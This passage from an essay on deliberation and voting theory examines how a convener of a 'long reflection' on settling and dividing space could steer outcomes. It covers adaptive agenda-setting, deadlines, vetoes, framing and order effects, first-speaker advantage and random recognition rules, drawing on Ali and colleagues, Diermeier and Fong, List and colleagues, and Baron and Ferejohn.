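Ali and colleagues call a choice problem manipulable if, for every plan other than the setter's favourite, there is another plan that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. Their main theorem is that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite plan whatever the default if and only if the problem is manipulable. If there are m plans and nobody is indifferent between any two, m − 1 rounds are always enough.

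The proof generalizes the reasoning about the four plans. Let φ(p) be the best plan the setter can obtain from default p in one vote. With one round left, the result is φ(p). With two rounds left, she can propose φ(p) first. The final result is then φ(φ(p)) if the proposal passes and φ(p) if it fails, and a majority prefers φ(φ(p)) whenever the two differ. Each extra round applies φ once more and improves the result for her, until she reaches a plan to which she and a majority don't both prefer any other. In a manipulable problem, the only such plan is her favourite.

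A popular compromise can stop the setter from getting w. Suppose that all three voters rank x first but disagree about the rest, with rankings x, w, y, z for voter 1, x, y, z, w for voter 2, and x, z, w, y for voter 3. The setter's ranking and the default are unchanged. If z were still the default in the last round, she would propose x, because w can't beat z. The voters can therefore reject w in any earlier round and expect to get x. With a published list of w followed by y, she would have obtained w, because rejecting it would have led to y. Her freedom to adapt hurts her here because she can't commit to keeping x off the agenda.

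A convener who adapts her proposals also has less need to choose the voting procedure carefully. With a fixed order, a compromise that would win under the amendment procedure can lose under the successive procedure. When the convener makes her proposals as she goes, the two procedures lead far-sighted voters to the same outcome, according to another theorem by Ali and colleagues.

In the spatial model with one feature, the setter can't improve on any plan between the median voter's ideal point and her own. With two features, the problem is never manipulable if her ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points span, but with three or more features it is almost always manipulable.

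The reason is that a small sideways move takes the plan barely any further from the setter's ideal point. If the current plan is 10 units away, moving it 0.1 units at right angles to the direction she wants would put it 10.0005 units away. With two features, she can move sideways in only two directions, and a majority might not like either. With three, she can choose any direction in a plane, and a majority will like at least one of them unless four of the ideal points, counting hers, lie in one plane. She then tilts the proposal slightly towards her ideal point, enough to leave her better off without losing the majority.

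This works even if the voters almost agree with one another and the setter's ideal point is far from all of theirs. If the group is considering a question with only one or two features, she can create the conditions for it by bundling in a third, even one on which the default already suits her.

### Dividing a resource

Questions about dividing something can be manipulated however many features they have. Ali and colleagues define a distribution problem by two conditions. First, if anyone has less than the most they could get, either somebody else has something to lose or another plan would make everyone better off. Second, if anyone has something to lose, another plan would take part of it and make everyone else better off.

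Under these conditions, whenever the setter has less than her maximum, she can find a plan that benefits her and every voter except possibly one. A supermajority rule therefore doesn't protect the voters, although it can slow her down. With n voters and a quota of q votes, where q is less than n, she can get everything in

n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up.

Roughly speaking, she can do without n − q votes in each round, so she can take everything from that many people at a time. The table shows what this implies for 99 voters.

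| Votes needed | Voters she can do without | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 3 |
| 66 | 33 | 3 |
| 75 | 24 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 11 |
| 98 | 1 | 99 |
| 99 | 0 | No number |

Suppose voters A, B and C start with 40, 30 and 20 units, and the setter has 10. Under majority rule, she takes A's share in the first round, B's in the second and C's in the third. If A and B rejected her first proposal, she would still have two rounds in which to take both their shares. A and B end up with nothing either way, so only C has anything to gain by resisting.

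A and B are therefore indifferent, so the result depends on how they break ties. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter always breaks the same tie in the same way. If A and B voted against the setter in early rounds but for her in the last two, she would get only 80 units and C would keep 20. Real people who were about to lose everything might well vote no out of anger. But the setter doesn't depend entirely on ties. When the options are numerous but finite and nobody is ever exactly indifferent, she still gets close to her favourite outcome if there are enough rounds.

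Bundling is especially powerful here because adding payments to any other question turns it into a distribution problem. The possibility of payments is enough to give the setter control, even if she pays no one in the end. If the question is which public projects to build, for example, she can get every project approved, including wasteful ones, and make the voters bear all the costs.

A convener who wanted humanity to settle space quickly could similarly combine the pace of settlement and the allocation of galaxies in one vote. A rule that each vote must concern a single subject would make this harder, but it wouldn't help once the group was deciding how to divide the galaxies.

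Ali and colleagues write about legislatures, but sharing out cosmic resources also looks like a distribution problem, since galaxies can be counted, divided and reassigned much as money can. If the comparison holds, a sole agenda setter with a known deadline would need only three rounds to take everything under any quota of up to two-thirds.

The comparison is weaker for people who care about what happens everywhere, not just about their own share. Someone who wants all of space left untouched may gain nothing from receiving another party's galaxies, particularly if the setter develops the ones she takes. If many participants felt this way, the setter might find no reallocation that pleased enough of them. But a plan for space would still have more than two features, so the spatial result might apply instead.

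### A veto for each party

These results for distribution problems hold under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto. If every party has a veto, any party can keep the default in place by voting no each time, so the setter can't leave anyone worse off than under the default.

A veto would protect only the parties that held it, so the setter could still take from everyone else as long as the veto holders didn't object. Members of the public whose delegation held a veto would depend on their delegates to use it well. Future people would have no protection unless somebody held a veto for them.

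Vetoes also make the choice of default more important, because any party that likes the default can keep it. If vetoes applied to every decision, one party could stop changes that all the others wanted, including an end to the reflection, which is close to what Hanson feared. A narrower veto might avoid some of this by letting each party refuse a reduction in its own share of resources, while other matters went to an ordinary vote. The setter could then no longer win one party's support by offering it another party's share.

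### Talks without an end date

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that a setter who can keep revising the result forever is less powerful than one with a deadline. In their model too, one agenda setter makes all the proposals and each successful proposal becomes the new default. But the number of rounds has no fixed limit, and after each round there is a small chance that the process ends.

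In one example, three players divide ten dollars. Player 1 is the agenda setter and has a vote, so she needs one other player's support. The default gives the players 3, 3 and 4 dollars, and players vote yes when they are indifferent.

If the setter can make only one proposal, she offers 7 dollars to herself, 3 to player 2 and nothing to player 3. Player 2 gets the same as before and accepts. But if the setter is likely to get another turn, player 2 should refuse. If the first proposal passed, player 3 would have nothing left to lose, so the setter could then propose to keep all ten dollars and pass it with player 3's vote. Player 2 therefore protects player 3's share because her own depends on it. The setter ends up with 4 dollars and the others with 3 each.

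A known deadline removes this protection. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly two rounds. If the first proposal fails, the setter will propose 7, 3 and 0 in the second, and player 2 will accept. Player 3 expects to end up with nothing whatever happens in the first round, so he has no reason to oppose 7, 3 and 0 if the setter proposes it in that round. She then takes player 2's 3 dollars in the second round, again with player 3's vote.

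| Rounds | Setter | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote (default) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, with a known end | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No fixed end, and another round very likely | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study talks that end only when no proposer is able or willing to change the default. They think this describes bodies such as the EU's Council of Ministers, which takes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote.

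Ali and colleagues apply this way of ending to their four plans. If the group adopts x, the setter will then propose w, which beats x. Voters expect this, and a majority prefers y to w, so once the group has y, it won't exchange it for x. The group therefore moves from z to y and stops there. Voters could be sure that nothing would follow x only if there were a deadline and the setter proposed x in the last round.

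Ali and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of plans without ties, the setter does at least as well with several rounds and a deadline as with a single proposal, and at least as well with a single proposal as with no deadline. Unless the number of rounds never matters, there is some default from which she does strictly better in both comparisons. A setter who can choose will therefore want a deadline, and if none exists, she has a reason to invent a crisis that creates one.

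Open-ended talks can also produce better plans. In one of Diermeier and Fong's examples, five players each have a project whose benefits exceed its total cost. A setter who can make only one proposal gets three projects approved, her own and the two cheapest of the others. With repeated reconsideration, the group approves four.

But voters who fear the next proposal may also reject a change they would otherwise welcome. In the four-plan example, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y and still can't get it. In a long reflection without an end date, people might reject many such improvements because they fear what those changes would lead to.

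The protection also depends on the players' strategies. Diermeier and Fong assume that players respond only to the current default and don't choose at random. They mention other equilibria in which the setter randomizes her proposals and eventually gets her favourite outcome. These equilibria disappear if the group can vote on whether to discuss a plan. This suggests that an open-ended reflection should let its participants decide what goes on the agenda, even if only the convener may write the proposals.

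### Announced and random end dates

Even if a long reflection begins without an end date, somebody may later announce one. Ali and colleagues point out that their results apply from that moment, provided enough rounds remain. Three rounds are enough for a distribution problem under majority rule. If each round took ten years, an announcement thirty years ahead would give a sole agenda setter time to take everything.

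Earlier agreements wouldn't protect the participants, because the theorem holds for any default. They could spend centuries reaching a fair division and lose it in the last three rounds. The power to announce the end is therefore much more dangerous if the agenda setter has it or can influence whoever does.

Postponing the announcement may not be possible forever. A legislature's decision about next year's budget has a deadline because the year will begin. A long reflection would also have a deadline once humanity scheduled a step it couldn't undo, such as launching the first settlers under an agreed division. Participants could reconsider the division until the launch but not afterwards. A reflection that leads to irreversible action will therefore have a last round, although people may not know in advance when.

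The organizers could use this by ending the process at random. After each vote, they could hold a draw with a 1% chance of ending the reflection immediately. It would last 100 rounds on average, but nobody would know how many rounds remained. Diermeier and Fong model this kind of ending and prove that the setter gains nothing from her extra proposals when the chance of ending is small enough.

A high chance of ending would be less safe. Suppose the process in the ten-dollar example had a 40% chance of ending after each round. The setter could offer player 2 all ten dollars, planning to take them back with player 3's vote if there was another round. The offer would be worth 4 dollars to player 2 on average, more than her default of 3, so she might accept. The setter would then have a 60% chance of getting everything, for an average of 6 dollars instead of 4.

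The draw also couldn't have a known final date. If the rules said that the reflection must end within 500 rounds, people could reason backwards from round 500, much as they do with an ordinary deadline. The result would have to take effect at once, because even short notice might leave time for three quick votes. And the setter mustn't be able to learn the result early or influence it.

If a random draw ended the process, the plan then in force would become permanent, even if the group had adopted it only as a temporary step. Participants would have to treat every vote as possibly the last, which might make them more careful but would also discourage them from trying out ideas. A random end therefore seems better suited to dividing resources than to an inquiry in which people need to explore positions they may later abandon.

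### Many rounds and a small yolk

When the problem isn't one of distribution, a small yolk can still slow the setter down, because each winning proposal can be at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre than the one it replaces, where r is the yolk's radius.

Combining this limit with Ali and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how many rounds she would need, though they don't make this inference themselves. In their model, the final plan after k rounds is reached from the default in at most k steps, each to a plan that beats the one before it. The final plan can therefore be at most 2kr further from the centre than the default. If r is 0.01, each round adds at most 0.02, so moving the outcome outward by 1 takes at least 50 rounds.

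When proposals are adapted as the process goes on, the limit grows with every round, whereas with a published agenda and far-sighted voters it would be 0.04 however many votes the group held. A parliament that considers a bill for a few weeks may never hold 50 votes on it, but a reflection with one vote a year would hold 50 in 50 years. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill once imagined, the limit would rise to 200, so it would offer little protection.

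The actual movement could be much slower, because 2r is the most that one step can add. As with sincere voters, the setter would make no progress if people ignored very small gains. Here, the gain is the difference between the final plan that accepting a proposal would lead to and the one that rejecting it would lead to.

How many rounds are safe therefore depends on the question. A group with broadly similar views can vote for several rounds on a question that doesn't involve dividing resources before adaptive proposals move the outcome far, but a group dividing galaxies by majority rule may lose everything in three rounds.

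### Fixed preferences and a single setter

The model assumes that everyone's preferences are known and never change. A long reflection is meant to change them, and a convener could hardly plan 50 rounds ahead without knowing what people would want by then. This makes the early stages safer than they are in the model. Near the end, though, participants may have settled views, and the convener may know them well. If the group is dividing resources, she needs only the last few rounds to get the division she wants.

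Voters also have to look ahead correctly. Adaptive proposals work on sincere voters and on perfectly far-sighted ones, but they may not work on people in between. Ali and colleagues think this depends on what kind of mistakes people make and whether everyone makes the same ones.

Evidence from real legislatures suggests that control of the agenda is valuable but doesn't show that it amounts to dictatorship. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler's finding that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence, and Fouirnaies's finding that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Diermeier and Fong cite Knight's estimates, which put the value of proposal power below what a standard bargaining model predicts, and suggest that voters who protect one another's shares could explain the gap.

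Ali and colleagues also leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda or when voters form blocs. In their model, one person makes every proposal and voters have no way to bind themselves. In the division among A, B and C, any two voters could stop the setter by agreeing to reject every plan that gave either of them less than the default. The agreement would have to hold even when she offered one of them the other's share.

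## Framing and the order of arguments

The voting models leave out the changes of mind that a long reflection is supposed to produce. Deliberation could weaken a convener, because people who talk for long enough may stop having the kinds of preferences that produce cycles. But it could also give her new ways to steer them, by framing the question and choosing the order in which they hear the arguments.

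The political theorist David Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, took the hopeful view that discussion tends to produce sets of preferences that majority voting can handle. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, similarly argued that results about cycles don't make democratic decisions impossible, because deliberation can bring about the conditions under which such decisions make sense.

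### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The main condition is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged from left to right, in the same order for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, it means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

In the cycle over the three plans for space, each plan is some group's last choice, so none can go in the middle. B can go in the middle if group 3 instead ranks the plans C, B, A, as in the example where B was a compromise. Whenever preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, and nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences under a rule that selects it.

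People can agree on what a choice is about without agreeing on what to choose. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, calls this "meta-agreement". List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, illustrate it with a choice between energy sources. People who discuss the options may come to see the question as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal third. Someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse, but both rankings fit the same line, which runs from coal through gas to wind.

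Real groups rarely fit one line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come. They find the order of options that fits the most people and calculate

S = number of people whose rankings fit that order ÷ number of people in the group.

If nobody is indifferent between options, S can't fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four, or 2/15 with five. The cycle over the three plans has the lowest possible value, 2/3.

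A high S makes a cycle less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that 49 of 100 participants rank the plans A, B, C, 48 rank them B, C, A, and 3 rank them C, A, B. The rankings of 97 participants fit the same line, with B in the middle. Yet A beats B by 52 to 48, B beats C by 97 to 3, and C beats A by 51 to 49. Three people are enough to complete the cycle because two of the votes are so close.

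### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question panels of experts who disagree, and then answer the original interview questions again.

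The polls covered 13 issues. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, on how to meet demand for power. The others were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and two local matters in New Haven, Connecticut (flights from the airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue). The table groups the issues by how much public attention they had received beforehand. The last two columns divide the participants by how well they answered factual questions at the end, and leave out three Texas polls that had too few of these questions.

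| Prior attention | Issues | Average S before | Average change in S | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

Preferences became more single-peaked on issues that people hadn't thought about much. The largest change was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven, where S rose from 0.515 to 0.803. The options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The number of options also affects S, but the pattern remained after List and colleagues roughly corrected for it.

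The New Haven poll also helps show that the discussions caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, most or all of the increase on the tax revenue question came while that half was discussing it.

The evidence that learning matters is weaker. People who were well informed at the end of the weekend may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as education, and those differences could explain why their preferences became more orderly.

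People did not generally move towards the same answer. An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. So meta-agreement, or something that looks like it, can increase while people still disagree about what to do.

This is encouraging for a long reflection, whose questions have received little public attention so far. The polls show a change in S, which makes future cycles less likely. They don't show deliberation eliminating a cycle at the top, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before anyone met.

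The weekend changed which option was the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues. In one of the Texas polls, the number of people whose first choice was new wind or solar power fell from 103 to 65, while the number who put conservation first rose from 25 to 115. This shift may well have been a sensible response to good information. It also means that whoever writes the briefing materials and selects the experts for such an event could have a large effect on the result, even if nobody can manipulate the voting itself.

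### The power to supply the dimension

Meta-agreement removes one source of a convener's power, the order of votes, but it may give her another if she can influence which dimension people agree on. Suppose the three groups start with their usual cycle, and the convener can persuade them to see the plans in any of three ways.

If the question is how much of space people should settle, plan B might be in the middle, between A, which settles the most, and C, which settles nothing. If the question is how much control a common authority should have, A might be in the middle, between B, which lets communities go their own way, and C, which needs a universal ban. If the question is whether humanity should commit to unity or variety, C might be in the middle, because it commits humanity to neither.

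| Shared question | Order of the plans | Group that changes | Its new ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much should people settle? | A, B, C | Group 3 | C, B, A | B |
| How much common control should there be? | B, A, C | Group 2 | B, A, C | A |
| Unity or variety? | A, C, B | Group 1 | A, C, B | C |

Each framing of the question produces a different winner. In every case only one group changes its ranking, and it swaps only its second and third choices, so nobody gives up a favourite plan. The participants could even feel that the discussion had cleared up a confusion, since the cycle is gone and the compromise in the middle has won.

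Something similar may have happened in the Australian poll, which took place before the country's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Participants compared a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before the weekend, the elected president was the Condorcet winner and was in the middle of the order that fitted the most people. Afterwards, the appointed president was in both positions, and the number of participants who ranked it first rose from 69 to 209.

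The Australian case doesn't show that anyone supplied the new dimension on purpose. The new order could simply reflect people changing their minds about the merits of an elected president. It does show that people don't all adopt a new dimension at once. Among the less informed participants, S fell from 0.860 to 0.682, partly because many of them still had rankings that fitted the old order.

A convener would have less room to choose a dimension if the options had an obvious order, as the options for sharing tax revenue did. List and colleagues found that S also rose on most of the issues without such an order, and concluded that people can construct a shared dimension as well as discover one. A convener has most influence when the participants have to construct the dimension. Participants might also take their rankings from politicians they trust. The politicians would then have supplied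 the dimension, and the participants' preferences would look orderly without their having thought much about the options.

Getting people to agree on a dimension may be harder than the energy example suggests. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, summarizes Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello's objection that meta-agreement produces single-peaked preferences only if everybody understands the dimension in the same way and puts each option in the same place on it. The considerations at its two ends also have to exclude each other, because someone who accepts both may start to judge options by how well they balance the two, which adds another dimension. Questions about dividing resources pose a further problem, because they may have no middle option, as with the three divisions of space.

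### Riker's cases and Mackie's reply

The political scientist William Riker thought majority rule was unpredictable when it had no equilibrium. He accepted that a shared dimension would prevent cycles, but expected people to share one only on minor issues. He also thought politicians have a strong reason to break up a shared dimension, because a politician who is losing on the existing issue can introduce another one that divides the winning side.

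Riker's most famous example is slavery in the United States before the Civil War. In his account, the Democrats had long held together a winning coalition on economic questions, and their opponents gained from raising an issue that split it between North and South. This ended with Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, when, according to Riker, voters' preferences among the four candidates contained a cycle. He also gives the example of a 1956 bill to fund school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The amendment passed, but the amended bill failed because it had lost southern members' support. Riker thought that some opponents of any federal spending had voted for the amendment to kill the bill.

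In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie disputes these accounts. He argues that Riker inferred the cycles from doubtful guesses about how people would have ranked the options. On Mackie's reading of the 1860 election, Stephen Douglas would have beaten each of the other candidates in a direct contest. Mackie also rejects the idea that slavery became an issue because ambitious losers needed one, arguing that many people cared about it for its own sake.

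Mackie's objection matters for a long reflection because adding a dimension to a debate may improve it. If participants were discussing only how fast to settle space, someone who asked how settlement would affect animals would add a dimension and might divide a majority. A rule against adding dimensions would exclude that question, and it would have kept slavery off the agenda too. An honest participant and a manipulative one can raise the same issue, so the other participants have to judge the issue itself instead of the motives behind it.

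### The advantage of speaking first

Computer simulations show another way that discussion can influence its own result. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) models a discussion in which participants take turns announcing how they rank the options. After each announcement, everyone else may move towards the ranking they have just heard. How far they move depends on how much weight they give the speaker's opinion relative to their own.

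In the model, discussion usually makes preferences easier to combine, but when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tends to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them. Sahrani repeated the simulations using rankings without ties and found that no cycles remained when people gave their own opinion less than 73% of the weight. Under one measure of the distance between rankings, discussion could create a cycle in a group that had none when that weight was between 73% and 85%.

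The three plans help to explain this result. Suppose people measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs of options on which they differ, and give their own opinion 80% of the weight. They minimize

0.8 × (distance from own ranking)² + 0.2 × (distance from the ranking announced)².

Someone who hears the reverse of her ranking, which differs on all three pairs, moves one step towards it because this reduces the total from 1.8 to 1.6. If the two rankings differ on only two pairs, moving would increase the total from 0.8 to 1, so she keeps her ranking. None of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B is the reverse of another, so a group that has reached this cycle can go on talking forever without anyone changing their ranking.

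In simulations of group deliberation, who speaks first can matter a great deal. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups of 3 to 99 participants, who started with random rankings of three options and random levels of influence over each other. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the final group ranking, or tied for the closest, in about 36% of cases. The figure was about 8% for participants who neither spoke first nor had the most influence.

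Speaking first reduced the distance between a participant's original ranking and the group's final ranking by 21.7 percentage points of the maximum possible distance. Being the most influential participant reduced it by only 2.4 points on average. The second speaker also had an advantage (about 10 points over the last speaker in groups of 51), but position made no difference from the fifth speaker onwards. When the most influential person in a group of 23 or more also spoke first, the group always ended up with exactly that person's ranking.

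These simulated people make no errors of reasoning. The first speaker has an advantage because only she announces her original opinion. By the time the second person speaks, she has already moved towards the first, and the third has already moved twice. Changing the order in later rounds probably wouldn't help much, because the new first speaker would already have been influenced by the old one.

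Orderly preferences may partly result from this advantage. S was about 0.23 higher in groups where the first speaker ended up closest to the result than in other groups. A convener could therefore point to a group's single-peaked preferences as a sign of good deliberation even if its members had mostly followed whoever she called on first.

Discussion also gives participants opportunities to exaggerate. In one of Sahrani's examples, a stubborn participant ranks the plans A, B, C, while everyone else ranks them B, A, C and gives her opinion the same weight as their own. If she announces her true ranking, the others may not move, because no ranking lies between hers and theirs. If she claims to rank the plans A, C, B, the others compromise on A, B, C, her true ranking.

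It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a real discussion. The simulated participants announce rankings without giving reasons, and they never move away from someone they distrust. The first speaker's advantage also falls from 21.7 to 4.7 points if they give their own opinion at least half the weight. Sahrani tested a related model, in which people move towards a weighted average of their group's views, on data from 247 participants in America in One Room, a large deliberative event before the 2020 presidential election. Assuming that nobody changed their mind predicted individual participants' views better than the model did. Real people seem less easily led than simulated ones, and a long reflection would give them more time to recover from a bad start.

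### How wording and order affect moral judgements

Experiments on framing show that the description of a choice can change people's answers. In the best-known one, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain programme, but only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

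Experts in moral reasoning do not seem to be immune to such effects. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published a study of more than 300 professional philosophers, along with larger groups of other academics and non-academics. They varied the order in which participants saw well-known moral cases. In one, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

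The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be acceptable when causing the same harm as a means would not be. This is especially relevant to a long reflection because participants may not be able to use their principles to correct verdicts that were influenced by the order of examples. The principles themselves may depend on which example came first.

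In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman included a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects of framing or order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had already held a stable opinion.

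These were brief surveys that people answered alone, so they are little evidence of what happens after years of discussion. The political scientist James Druckman has found that other people's arguments can greatly weaken framing effects. In an experiment with Kjersten Nelson, participants read an article on campaign finance that emphasized either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article affected their opinions, and the effect lasted if they then talked only with people who had read the same version, but disappeared if they talked with people who had read the other one. In a later study of problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, he found that exposure to the opposing frame and discussion in mixed groups often reduced framing effects and sometimes eliminated them.

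Druckman's findings suggest that a convener's framing will be most effective when she also keeps competing frames from the participants. Telling people to reflect harder may not protect them, but meeting people who have heard a different framing often does. This works less well against frames that everyone shares. If every briefing book calls the galaxies "resources", no group will contain anyone who has heard them described as wilderness. Mixed discussion also can't entirely remove the effects of order, because people have to hear one argument before another.

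### Where idealized reflection ends

Philosophers face a version of this problem even when they imagine reflection under perfect conditions. On one view of ethics, a person ought to value what she would value if she knew all the relevant facts, had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealize the same person, and that they may produce different values. Someone who spends a century among monks and then a century among economists might end up with different values from someone who does so in the opposite order, even if both eventually learn the same facts. Consulting an ideal version of the person may not settle which order to follow, because there are many possible ideal versions and they might choose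 differently. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles which procedure has final authority. At some point, people may simply have to decide which kinds of reflection to trust.

Lukas Gloor, who also doubts that there are moral truths independent of what people care about, emphasizes that setting up a reflection procedure requires judgement calls. People have to decide what environment to reflect in, whom to talk to, and how open to stay to arguments that would change their most basic goals. In a long reflection, the convener would make many of these decisions for everyone.

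A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, would see a conclusion that depends on the order of the arguments as a sign of error. If one group concludes that humanity should settle space and another that it should not, at least one of them is wrong. But a realist could accept some effects of order. Some arguments are easier to understand after others, as algebra is easier after arithmetic, so one order may better help people find the truth.

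An anti-realist can accept that two groups have both reflected well and reached different conclusions, with no further fact about which is right. This makes the convener's power more serious in one respect. If realism is true, she can lead people away from the answer, but someone may later discover the mistake. For an anti-realist, her choice of order partly determines what the answer is, so there may be no mistake to discover. One could still object that she had no right to make that choice for everyone else, or that the participants themselves don't want their values to depend on something so arbitrary.

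Rafiee Rad and colleagues make a similar distinction about the advantage of speaking first. If a question has a correct answer, letting a recognized expert speak first might improve the result, provided the group can recognize expertise. If it has no correct answer, deliberation is valuable because it treats people fairly, and an advantage for the first speaker is simply unfair.

### Running separate groups in parallel

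A long reflection could test for these effects by dividing people at random into separate groups and giving each group the same arguments in a different order. The New Haven poll did this on a small scale with its two topics. A single group couldn't run the test on itself, because its members can't forget the arguments they heard first.

The test needs many groups, however large each one is. People who deliberate together influence one another, so two groups of 5,000 provide only two independent results. Suppose ten groups hear the case for settlement first and ten hear the case against it first, and eight of the first ten and three of the second ten endorse settlement. That gap could still be due to chance. If order had no effect and the same 11 groups would have endorsed settlement either way, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. If nine of the first ten and three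 of the second ten endorsed settlement, the figure would be about 2%.

Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so nobody could test them all. Ten orders are enough to put every argument in every position once. Testing only those ten is a reasonable compromise if the first few positions have most of the influence, as they do in the simulations, but it could miss effects that depend on a particular sequence of three or four arguments.

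If the groups reached the same conclusion despite hearing the arguments in different orders, the convener's choice of order was probably not decisive. Realists could also take the agreement as some evidence that the conclusion was correct. That evidence would be weaker if one convener had written the arguments for every group, because the groups could all have inherited the same framing. Having rival teams write the materials would test the effect of framing better than changing the order would.

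If the groups disagreed, the participants would learn that order mattered, but not which order was best. That would still be useful to know before an irreversible decision. If eight out of ten groups endorsed a plan after hearing the arguments in one order, and only two out of ten did after hearing them in another, the participants would have a good reason to wait. A convener with only one group would have seen a single confident answer, with no sign that it depended on the order.

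MacAskill suggests that AI systems might supply the moral arguments. This could make such tests easier to run, since an AI adviser could present the arguments to each participant in a separately randomized order. But it could also remove one of the protections that Druckman found. A speaker in a hall has to choose one order for everyone, and the audience can discuss what they heard. If an AI adviser talked to participants privately, whoever controlled it could have it use the order and framing most likely to persuade each of them. Participants would need some way to see what it had told the others.

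The groups would also have to stay apart until they had reached their conclusions. This would be very hard over a century, since one persuasive book could reach all of them, and their conclusions would no longer be independent. If humanity eventually wanted a common decision, the groups would have to meet and compare their findings. Somebody would have to choose which group reported first, and judging by the simulations, that group would have an advantage.

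## Taking turns or drawing lots for the right to propose

An agenda setter who makes every proposal can often get the result she wants, especially when the group is dividing something. One remedy is for members to take turns proposing or to draw lots for the right to propose. The rule that decides who may propose next is called a recognition rule, because in many legislatures the chair "recognizes" a member who wants to speak.

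Taking turns and drawing lots can both give everyone the same chances beforehand. How equal the result is depends largely on whether an accepted proposal is final and whether people know who will propose next.

### A new draw for each proposal

Baron and Ferejohn (1989) developed the standard model in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. An odd number of members, n, have a fixed amount to divide. A random draw selects one of them to propose a division. If a majority accepts it, the process ends. Otherwise, there is another draw. An amount received one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth.

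The model's main prediction assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Everyone then has the same prospects before each draw, so each member expects 1/n of the total. A member who helps to reject a proposal has to wait a round for those prospects, which makes them worth δ/n to her now. She will therefore accept any offer of at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides her own, so she pays that many members δ/n each, gives the others nothing, and keeps

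1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The table shows the result when delay costs nothing (δ = 1).

| Members | Proposer's share | Share of each supporter | Supporters | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 54.5% | 9.1% | 5 | 5 |
| 101 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 50 | 50 |

In the group of 101, the proposer gets 51 times as much as each of her supporters. They accept because a rejection would only put them back in the same lottery. If delay makes the payoff worth less, she keeps more, about 55% of the total when δ is 0.9.

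If five or more sufficiently patient members do remember earlier rounds, any division can be an equilibrium, including an equal one, because the group can punish a greedy proposer by shutting her out of later agreements. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan 2019) sets such equilibria aside, partly because they need more coordination. That is reasonable for a legislature in a hurry, but people who had deliberated together for decades might well manage the coordination.

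### What an equal chance is worth

Before the draw, every member of the group of 101 expects the same share, slightly under 1%. A legislature that divides a new budget every year can rely on luck to even out. If a long reflection divides space only once, the result of a single draw is permanent. On MacAskill's rough figures, there are ten trillion galaxies to divide, so one participant would get about five trillion and 50 would get none.

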